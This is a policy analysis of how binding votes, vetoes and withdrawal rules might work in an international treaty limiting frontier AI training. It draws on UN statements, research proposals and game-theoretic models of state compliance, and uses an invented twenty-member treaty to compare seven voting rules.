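The claim about authority rests on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. The principle applies even if the states building AI are honest, because an honest government may still count only its own citizens. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. Suppose a new system would benefit only Americans but might kill people everywhere at the same rate. If a government that counted only Americans would accept a 2.4 per cent chance of catastrophe, one that counted everybody would accept only about 0.1 per cent. If everyone benefited equally, the two limits would be the same. So the argument depends on who gains from AI as well as who is in danger, which helps explain why governments so often ask for both a say and access to AI.

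Political theorists call the general idea the all-affected principle, meaning that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when four men propose to a woman, her choice affects them deeply, but they have no right to vote on it. A defender can answer that the men have no right to marry her, whereas people do have a right not to be killed. But this answer supports a veto, not just a vote. If nobody may impose a deadly risk on others without their consent, then every exposed state should have a veto, and Malawi, for example, could stop any frontier training run in the world. Majority voting is a compromise, since it requires the consent of most states but not all of them.

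Exposure is also a weak argument for giving states equal votes. A global catastrophe would kill people in the United States and China too, and it would threaten far more people in India, which has 1.4 billion, than in Tuvalu, which has ten thousand. The argument is most convincing when a state wants to keep a limit low, because it is then asking others not to endanger it. It is much weaker when a majority wants to raise a limit over the objections of states that fear the danger.

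### What its supporters ask for

Governments that use this argument usually ask for much less than a binding vote. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered at the Geneva Dialogue in July, the G77 warned that AI governance would fail if only the countries with the most advanced technology shaped it. It then asked for permanent support for building AI capacity, money to pay for it, a Dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination inside the UN. None of these would let its members decide a threshold. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) similarly rejected governance by "a handful of large economies alone".

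Demand for a say in AI governance has grown quickly. According to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, 128 delegations raised AI at the UN in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. António Guterres said developing countries should have an equal voice on AI, as on climate change.

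*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the same meetings. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted rules that "every State has had the opportunity to shape". A state can have that opportunity without getting the rules it wants, or even without having a vote. Türkiye went further and called for a UN convention on AI, but President Erdoğan did not say how its members would vote.

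Several other governments seemed more worried about limits on AI than about AI itself. Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia", Argentina promised not to regulate in advance, and India defended each country's right to develop its own models. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If these governments had binding votes, they might well cast them against a strict threshold.

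Researchers and campaigners are also cautious about how much power to ask for. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) proposes that the Dialogue set up a permanent group on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and a mandate to commission its own technical assessments. Governments from poorer countries would help write the risk frameworks instead of taking them from AI companies. This would give those governments a stronger voice, since a government with its own evidence is harder to dismiss, but it would not give them a vote. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that two networks of civil society groups from developing countries called for stronger participation and criticised the concentration of AI in a few companies.

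Few states ask for binding votes, probably in part because some diplomats think the United States would never agree. Another likely reason is that a binding vote would also bind the states that asked for it. In its statement, the Group of 77 insists on national sovereignty and "policy space", and a government that wants a vote on what American companies may train would have to accept votes on its own data centres.

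### Reputation as a penalty for leaving

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, offers a more detailed design in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study, and contributors included Alibaba and Tencent. The study cites a UN count in which only seven of the 193 UN members had joined all seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118 had joined none. It also criticises some major countries for dominating an agenda and then withdrawing from it.

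Their remedy is to assess every country's participation and compliance continuously and link the results to its international reputation, to "curb arbitrary withdrawal behaviors as much as possible". In the inequality from the opening section, a bad reputation would lower the value of staying out (X). A state with B at 10, L at 40 and X at 4 tolerates a 15 per cent chance of being outvoted, and would tolerate 17.5 per cent if a poor rating reduced X to 3. Losing access to chips reduced X to −6 and raised the figure to 40 per cent.

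Reputation is therefore likely to be a weak penalty for a frontier AI state. The United States announced its departure from 66 organisations in one memorandum, evidently undeterred by the damage to its reputation. A small country that needs loans and investors has more reason to fear a bad rating, so the mechanism could retain the states whose departure would matter least. The group also criticises export controls and technological blockades, which include the stronger penalties that other states might use against a frontier AI state.

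The same study proposes a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. The platform would set standards and have some authority to oversee them, and conventions would gradually create binding duties. Hearings based on consensus-building would review how major decisions were made, and "affected parties" would have supervisory rights. In an emergency, countries could jointly suspend hazardous research or stop a dangerous release.

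But the study doesn't specify a voting rule. The Assembly could approve the platform by majority but cannot make the United States or China comply. A convention would bind only the states that ratified it, and its text would have to specify whether a majority could later tighten the limits. If emergency suspensions needed consensus, as the study's emphasis on consensus might suggest, the government whose company was causing the emergency could block them.

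### A narrow binding core

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) proposes making far less of AI governance binding. Binding duties would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to a system if its training used more operations than a set limit, between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, and it had shown abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Even the lower figure is a hundred times the size of the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would normally allow.

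Beyond this core, governments and companies would cooperate voluntarily on methods for testing models and reporting incidents. Each country would decide everything else for itself, including how companies may deploy AI, what content AI may produce and how to support its own industry.

Stauffacher takes the idea from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left most other regulation to each country. The comparison explains the narrow scope well, but banking regulation is a poor precedent for binding votes. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, has members from only 28 jurisdictions. It decides by consensus, and its standards have no legal force until governments adopt them.

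Computing power becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as training methods improve, so Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold on a fixed schedule. He does not say whether the panel's conclusions would take effect automatically. If they did, its forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity, could change the limit without any government's approval. If governments had to approve the change, the treaty would need a voting rule, which Stauffacher does not provide. His proposal therefore leaves open whether Malawi could outvote the United States or would have no vote at all. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, so it would probably resist giving them power over a threshold.

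A narrow core might reassure a builder that one treaty will not lead to international control of all AI, but it would do less to reduce the loss from any single defeat (L). This design leaves rules on labelling and data to each country, and a frontier company can usually tolerate such rules from foreign governments. An order to stop its most advanced training run would harm the company far more, and the core would cover such orders.

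### Access in exchange for consent

Stauffacher thinks most governments would reject any binding treaty that seemed designed to keep them from catching up. He would therefore combine the limits with help in adapting open models, regional computing centres and public funding for models such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities released with its weights, data and training methods. He warns that many poorer countries think the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share peaceful technology was poorly kept, and that promises about AI would need early funding to be credible. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) makes a similar link through a single framework with annexes that governments would negotiate separately.

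*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), a white paper available from the research institute GovAI, tries to address the concerns of both frontier AI states and other countries. Frontier states restrict access partly because a model that helps a hospital may also help someone make a weapon. The paper proposes "safety assurance" so that these states can share more without increasing that danger, better ways for other countries to participate, and efforts to bring both sides' interests closer together. It also recommends stronger regional bodies to amplify the other countries' voices. Its published summary mentions no voting rule and does not specify whether those countries could ever outvote the frontier states.

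A state with frontier AI can offer other states access to its systems as a way to avoid giving them authority over thresholds. Their governments can also show the public a new computing centre more easily than a vote on a distant council. But Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that frontier AI states could degrade or cut off a service that others had come to depend on. A seat in a treaty body is harder to take back, though it is worth little if the frontier AI state leaves.

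The demands for safety and access can also conflict. Stauffacher counts on open models for cheap access, including Chinese ones that anyone can download and adapt. If a threshold stopped developers from releasing the weights of dangerous models, poorer countries might lose the best systems they could afford. A government that had asked for both would then have to choose, and the speeches from Nigeria and India suggest that many would choose access.

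### What non-frontier states can withhold

Builders are more likely to accept the risk of being outvoted if they need something from the states that would outvote them. States without frontier AI control several things that builders want, but poor countries control very few of them.

| Resource | Some of the main holders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Dependence on American protection and technology |
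| Minerals | DR Congo, South Africa, Chile, Australia | China refines much of the supply |
| Sites and energy for data centres | Gulf states, Norway, Malaysia | Builders can expand at home |
| Customers | European Union, India, Japan, Brazil | Losing a model hurts its users too |
| A joint frontier project | Europe, Canada, Japan and others together | Very high cost and imported chips |

The suppliers of chips and chip-making machines could do the most to delay a builder. But the United States already works closely with several of them through Pax Silica, which *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes as a coalition whose members get access to chips, computing power and minerals on condition that they align with Washington. A supplier can also bargain only for itself. For example, the Netherlands would have less reason to hold out for votes for everyone if it gained a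 seat on the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose.

Minerals give some poorer countries influence. Congolese and South African leaders connected their minerals with AI at the UN in September. DR Congo mines well over half of the world's cobalt, and the price roughly doubled after it restricted exports in 2025. However, most cobalt goes into batteries rather than chips, and Chinese companies own many of the mines. China has used minerals most effectively against the United States, restricting rare earth exports in 2025 and obtaining a truce in the tariff war.

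Data centres need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. A country that hosts one could inspect it or cut its power, but AI developers would then put their most important training runs elsewhere, most likely at home. War has also made some foreign sites less attractive. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

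Customers abroad are a stronger source of influence. American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025, according to RAND figures reported by Third World Network, and most of the people who might use them live outside the United States. So far, governments have made little use of this influence. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

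Legal scholars disagree about how much a large market's rules affect other countries. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so a strict European rule won't necessarily protect people elsewhere. Another scholar they cite replies that companies may follow the strictest rule worldwide if it requires changes to the model itself, because making a separate version for each market is expensive. Even then, a government that controls only access to its own market cannot easily stop developers from training a model abroad.

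Abecassis and colleagues propose that medium-sized economies build a frontier model together. They estimate that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion, which is too much for most of these countries alone but perhaps not for a large group. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 advanced chips, by one measure, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The EU's five planned "gigafactories" would each add at least 100,000. Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. That figure includes people who left for California long ago, who might return but are not currently available.

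Such a project could give its members more weight in negotiations, as its supporters hope. But it would also make them AI developers, who might prefer a veto for themselves to binding votes for all states. Any halt would then have to cover one more developer.

### Poor states without much to withhold

Most poor countries have little of any of these resources. About a third of humanity is still offline, according to Stauffacher, and many governments are too indebted to pay for the power stations and networks that AI needs. The World Internet Conference study reports that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and that AI chips cost 10 to 30 times as much relative to income in African countries as in rich ones.

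The main strength of states without frontier AI is their number. The Group of 77 includes about two thirds of UN members, enough to pass a resolution or to make a treaty look illegitimate if they all refused it. They could also refuse inspections, but this would give them little leverage, because inspectors would have little to find in countries without large data centres.

Poor countries would therefore need the rich countries that supply the AI builders to insist on votes for everyone. The suppliers might agree if they thought a treaty with broad support would last longer. But in the tax talks, Europe and Japan wanted consensus while African states wanted majority votes. The countries with influence over the builders may therefore oppose the voting rules that the more numerous poor countries want.

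Competition between Washington and Beijing might help states without frontier AI win binding votes. China presented its new AI cooperation organisation to poorer countries in July 2026, while the United States was promoting Pax Silica. During the Cold War, some non-aligned governments obtained aid from both sides. Schoemaker is more pessimistic, arguing that weak states are being asked to choose among ready-made blocs when they should be shaping the rules. Both powers are competing mainly by offering access and investment, and neither has offered other states a vote that could bind it.

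States without frontier AI may have to bargain soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China should promise to share power before either develops superintelligence, because a certain 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one of them had done so, it would have no incentive to share. Brazil and Kenya have almost no chance of winning that race, so they can't offer to share power in return. They can offer minerals, customers or cooperation, but these may lose value once a developer has AI powerful enough that it no longer needs them. An early promise would also help only if someone could still enforce it later.

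### If the builders refuse

The main objection to binding votes is that they would produce a treaty the builders don't join, just as the nuclear-armed states stayed out of the nuclear ban. One reply is that governments usually threaten to stay out or leave as a bargaining move. They seldom carry out their threats to leave international organisations, and the EU stayed in the tax talks after losing the vote it had called unacceptable. But the United States has recently carried out many such threats, and a regime that needs both builders would fail if either carried out its threat.

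Another argument for binding votes is that those building frontier AI will soon ignore a state that can only speak. States without nuclear weapons have argued for disarmament at every review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the five nuclear-weapon states still removed specific commitments from the draft in 2026. The tax talks suggest, however, that a state may have influence without winning votes if others need its cooperation. Rich countries lost the vote on procedure but still got wording they wanted, presumably because the majority needed them to ratify. A formal vote therefore matters most to countries that lack this kind of leverage.

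Whether other states should insist on binding votes depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose they value a treaty with binding votes at 10, a treaty with vetoes for the builders at 6, and no treaty at 0. If the talks would end when the builders refused binding votes, other states should insist only if they think the builders are at least 60 per cent likely to accept. If they value the veto treaty at only 2, because they expect the builders to ignore them under it, a 20 per cent chance of acceptance is enough. If they value the veto treaty at 6 but would still have an even chance of getting it after the builders refused, they need about a 43 per cent chance of acceptance.

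These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why non-frontier states might disagree about tactics. A government that mainly fears a catastrophe should be reluctant to risk losing a veto treaty, because even an agreement controlled by the United States and China could restrain both of them. A government that mainly wants technology and influence would get less from such a treaty, so it would have less to lose by holding out. But the delay would increase the danger for everyone, since a company might pass the threshold during the second round of talks.

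Demanding binding votes also does no harm if a builder would refuse the treaty with or without them. In September 2026 President Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", according to Dunya News, and an American government that believed this would have little reason to sign even if it held a veto. A government that feared AI enough might sign without one. Binding votes would prevent a treaty only if a builder was worried enough to accept limits but unwilling to let other states set them. The United States may be moving towards that position, since Trump said after meeting Xi in Shenzhen that November that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails".

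## One AI threshold decision under seven voting rules

A state that builds frontier AI and wants limits on it, but doesn't trust other states to set them, might accept one voting rule and reject another. This section compares seven rules by applying each to the same votes in a hypothetical treaty with twenty members.

Two of the members, A and B, build frontier AI. Six suppliers make chips, chip-making machines or other things the builders need, and the remaining twelve states do neither. The treaty already limits training runs, and the members are about to decide on one more proposal. Each of these four is equally likely to come up.

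| Proposal | In favour | States in favour | Weighted votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a training method that only A's companies use | All but A | 19 | 70 |
| Lower the limit on training runs | All but A and B | 18 | 50 |
| Make builders and suppliers share technology | The twelve and two suppliers | 14 | 30 |
| Ban the release of open models | Builders and suppliers | 8 | 80 |

In the last column, states have unequal votes. Out of 100 votes, A has 30, B has 20, each supplier has 5, and the twelve share 20. The twelve oppose the ban on open models because they can't afford anything better.

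### What passes

Under the four most straightforward rules, a proposal passes with a simple majority of states (11), two thirds of states (14), 85 per cent of the weighted votes (as in the International Monetary Fund), or two thirds of the weighted votes.

The double majority, adapted from the ozone treaty, requires support from more than half of the eight builders and suppliers and from more than half of the twelve. The ozone treaty also requires two thirds of all members, but adding that condition would not change the outcome here. The last two rules require two thirds of states and add protection for the builders. One puts A and B in a chamber, like those of the Seabed Authority, that blocks a proposal only if both object. The other gives each of them a veto.

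| Rule | What passes | Defeats for A, out of 4 | Value of membership to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of states | Method ban, lower limit, technology sharing | 3 | −20 |
| Two thirds of states | Method ban, lower limit, technology sharing | 3 | −20 |
| 85% of weighted votes | Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Two thirds of weighted votes | Method ban, open-model ban | 1 | 0 |
| Double majority | Method ban, lower limit | 2 | −10 |
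| Two thirds of states and a builders' chamber | Method ban | 1 | 0 |
| Two thirds of states and a veto for each builder | Nothing | 0 | 10 |

The final column uses the inequality from the opening section, with a benefit of 10 and a loss (L) of 40 from each defeat. Under the double majority, for example, A loses half the time, so membership is worth 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10. The benefit comes from the limit already in force, which also restrains B, so A can gain from a treaty even if its members never agree on anything new.

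### When A stays

A stays if membership is worth at least as much as its outside option (X). If X is 4, A stays only under the 85 per cent rule and the individual vetoes, where the others can never outvote it. If the other members can reduce X to −6, perhaps by withholding chips, A also stays under the weighted two-thirds rule and the builders' chamber. If X is −10, A is just willing to accept the double majority. It would accept one vote per state without further protection only if X fell to −20.

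Builder B has an easier choice, because it supports the ban on A's training method. With the same benefit, loss and outside option of 4, it would stay under the weighted two-thirds rule, where it never loses. But if A alone left, the total would fall to 70 votes, and a two-thirds majority would take 47. The suppliers and the twelve, with 50 votes between them, could then lower the training limit without B. Membership would be worth 0 to B, so it would leave too.

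A's departure would have the opposite effect under the chamber rule. B would become the chamber's only member, so its objection would be a majority there and would veto the decision. But B would gain less from a treaty that no longer restrained A.

While both builders are members, however, either builder can join the other states in banning a method that only its rival uses. Two governments that distrust each other might therefore insist on individual vetoes even if they did not fear the other eighteen states.

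### What the twelve win

The twelve want the first three proposals and oppose the fourth. With one vote per state and no protection for the builders, they pass all three, but A leaves unless its outside option is terrible. The best rule for the twelve therefore depends on how much pressure the members can put on A.

| A's outside option | Best rule for the twelve that keeps A | What they win |
|---|---|---|
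| 4 | 85% of weighted votes, or individual vetoes | Nothing beyond the existing limit |
| −6 | Builders' chamber | The method ban |
| −10 | Double majority | The method ban and the lower limit |
| −20 | Either rule based only on the number of states | Everything they want |

At −6, the weighted two-thirds rule would also keep A and pass the method ban, but it would impose the open-model ban on the twelve. That ban would pass with 80 weighted votes from only eight of the twenty states. The twelve would need to win over three of the six suppliers to stop it, because winning over two would still leave 70 votes in favour. The chamber rule is better for the twelve and no worse for A, which loses one vote in four under either rule.

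Suppose each of the twelve also gained 10 from membership and lost 40 from a defeat. Under the weighted two-thirds rule, membership would then be worth 0 to each of them, as it is to A, and they would also leave if their outside option were worth 4. If they stayed, they might ignore the ban. Forethought's review of voting systems lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting.

The 85 per cent rule also protects the twelve. Ten of them together hold nearly 17 votes, enough to block any decision. They can therefore stop the richer members from using the treaty against them, though they can't use this power to tighten a limit.

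### An opt-out and a short notice period

If any member may opt out of a decision it voted against, A never has to accept a loss. Membership is then worth 10 to A under all seven rules, and A stays even when X is 4. With simple majority voting, the members adopt a method ban, a lower limit and a duty to share technology, but none of these measures binds A. The method ban covers nineteen states, and no company in those states uses the method.

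The other members could attach a penalty to opting out, as the ozone treaty does when it limits trade with a member that refuses an amendment. A would obey only if the penalty was at least 40, the amount it loses by obeying. But under simple majority, with X still at 4, A would leave rather than face a penalty above 8, and with a smaller penalty it would stay and ignore the decision. In this example, no penalty makes A both stay and obey under a rule it would have rejected without the opt-out, unless the penalty also makes leaving worse.

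In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a short notice period for withdrawal of four months, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had begun to build one. Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

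Suppose A's loss of 40 would build up evenly over a year. If A gave four months' notice as soon as it lost a vote, it would lose about 13 before leaving and then receive its outside option of 4, for a total of about −9. Under the chamber rule, A has a three in four chance of gaining 10 and a one in four chance of that −9, so joining is worth about 5, slightly more than the 4 it gets by staying out. With the twelve months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, A would suffer the whole loss before it could leave, and it would not join.

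A four-month notice period could therefore persuade A to join when its outside option is 4, even under a rule that allows it to be outvoted. If A lost a vote, it would comply for four months and then leave. With an opt-out, A would remain a member permanently but never comply with a decision it had voted against.

### Rules that states will obey without enforcement

So far the example has mainly covered whether A would join. The Maggi and Morelli model from the opening section covers whether members would obey after losing a vote. In that model, the best rule that states will obey is either the majority rule they would choose if someone could enforce it or unanimity, never a rule between the two.

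The assumptions are the same as in the earlier two-state example, but there can be any number of members. All members are alike when they choose the rule. Each later learns only its own cost of taking part, which may be above or below the benefit that every state receives.

The best enforceable majority is the smallest one at which the winners gain at least as much as the losers lose. As a share of the members, it is

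(high cost − benefit) / (high cost − low cost)

Suppose the benefit is 1, the low cost 0.5 and the high cost 2. The required share is then two thirds, which means at least 14 of 20 states. If 14 are in favour, they gain 7 in total and the other six lose 6. If only 13 are in favour, the losses exceed the gains.

A state in the minority loses 1 by taking part. Since refusing would end all cooperation, it obeys if its expected gains from later decisions are worth at least 1 today. The table assumes each state has an independent 80 per cent chance of favouring any proposal.

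| Votes needed, out of 20 | Average gain per state from each decision | Least value an outvoted state must put on each decision, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.206 | 83% |
| 17 | 0.135 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.006 | No state can be outvoted |

Raising the requirement from 14 votes to 17 makes obedience harder to sustain. A state that loses under the stricter rule is just as tempted to refuse, but it can expect less benefit later because fewer useful proposals will pass. Only unanimity removes the temptation, but just over 1 per cent of proposals would then pass, and the members would get about 3 per cent of what they would gain under the 14-vote rule.

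In the invented treaty, by contrast, the chamber and the double majority are useful compromises. A already knows that it will often be in the minority, so a rule that halves its defeats can be enough to make it join. But A may still disobey after a defeat. Under the chamber system, with an outside option of −6, A expects each later decision to be worth 0 if it stays in and −6 if it is out. Defecting would save it 40 today but lose it 6 on each later decision, so it obeys only if it values each decision at least 87 per cent as much as the one before. Under the double majority, with an outside option of −10, A has nothing to lose by defecting, so it might sign the treaty and then break it after its first defeat.

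Maggi and Morelli admit that ending all cooperation is an implausible punishment, because the other members would want to resume cooperating. They suggest expelling the defector instead. That works when the other members can manage without the defector, but expelling A from a treaty that limits its training runs would only free it from the limit.

### When some states have more to lose

Maggi and Morelli expect unequal power to change their result. States that do well on their own are harder to punish, so the best rule that members will obey may give only those states a veto. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

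Later work supports this. In *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, Macé and Treibich (2021) find that when membership is voluntary, the states with the least reason to cooperate should get more votes than their stake in the decisions justifies. If nobody can enforce the decisions, some of these states may need a veto. In its account of an earlier version of this work, AMSE (2019), an economics school in Marseille, distinguishes states that need a veto, states that need extra votes and states that will comply anyway. At an outside option of 4, A needs a veto, while B needs only extra votes as long as A remains a member.

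Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, also extends Maggi and Morelli's model to unequal states. Caro-Burnett finds that the best rule these states will obey can be weighted voting, and that in some cases it resembles the UN Security Council, with its rotating seats. Unlike Maggi and Morelli, Caro-Burnett lets the organisation compromise by carrying out only part of an action.

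Such compromises would make A much more willing to stay in the invented treaty. If every proposal went only halfway, so that a defeat reduced A's payoff by 20 instead of 40, membership would be worth 5 under the chamber rule, and A would stay even with an outside option of 4. With an outside option of −6, A would accept any of the seven rules, including simple majority. The twelve might reasonably prefer getting half of three proposals to getting all of one, though a ban on a training method is harder to halve than a numerical limit.

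The example also assumes that every defeat harms A equally. Suppose instead that the harm to A is 10 from losing its training method, 40 from a lower limit and 70 from sharing its technology. The average is still 40, but of these three proposals only the method ban passes under the chamber rule, so membership is worth 7.5 to A, and A stays when its outside option is worth 4. If the harm is 70 from the method ban and 10 from technology sharing, membership under the chamber rule is worth −7.5, and A leaves even when its outside option is worth −6. A government would therefore need to know which proposals would pass under a rule, as well as how often it would lose.

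### Bargaining and secrecy

States in the example vote as they wish and never trade favours. With bargaining, the two rules that count only states would no longer give the same results. The duty to share technology gets exactly the 14 votes it needs under the two-thirds rule, so A could defeat it by winning over one state, whereas under simple majority A would have to win over four.

Bargaining matters even more under the weighted two-thirds rule. The method ban has 70 votes and would fail with 65 if one supplier changed sides. A would need to buy that vote in one case out of four. It could pay the supplier up to 24 each time and still prefer membership to an outside option of 4, and the suppliers would soon learn this.

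Bargaining could also change which proposals come to a vote, because governments seldom push proposals they expect to lose. If members brought only proposals that could pass under the weighted two-thirds rule, and brought the method ban and the open-model ban equally often, A would lose half the votes rather than a quarter. It would then leave if its outside option were worth −6.

A could also stay in the treaty, lose the vote and continue the banned work in secret. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this choice in a pause between two countries. Keeping to the pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. If getting caught leads to an open race, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating.

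But that chance becomes harder to maintain as both countries accumulate chips during the pause. In Gan's example, the leading country has twelve months to respond if its rival begins to cheat at the start, but less than six months if the rival begins after two years. The two countries then need about twice as much monitoring to deter cheating equally well. With the costs Gan assumes, the agreement can last until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. It can last only about three months if the leader expects to get 60 per cent of the control from an open race instead of half.

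A's outside option would change too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the value of racing to superintelligence as depending on how far ahead a state is, how much the winner gains and how bad the state thinks a catastrophe would be. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, as the paper assumes, even a state certain to win would expect a net loss from racing if it thought a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory was good. A's fear of catastrophe could therefore lower its outside option even if the other members imposed no penalty. The paper also finds cases in which the leader pauses while the state behind it races, so B could be harder to keep in the treaty than A, even though B would lose fewer votes.
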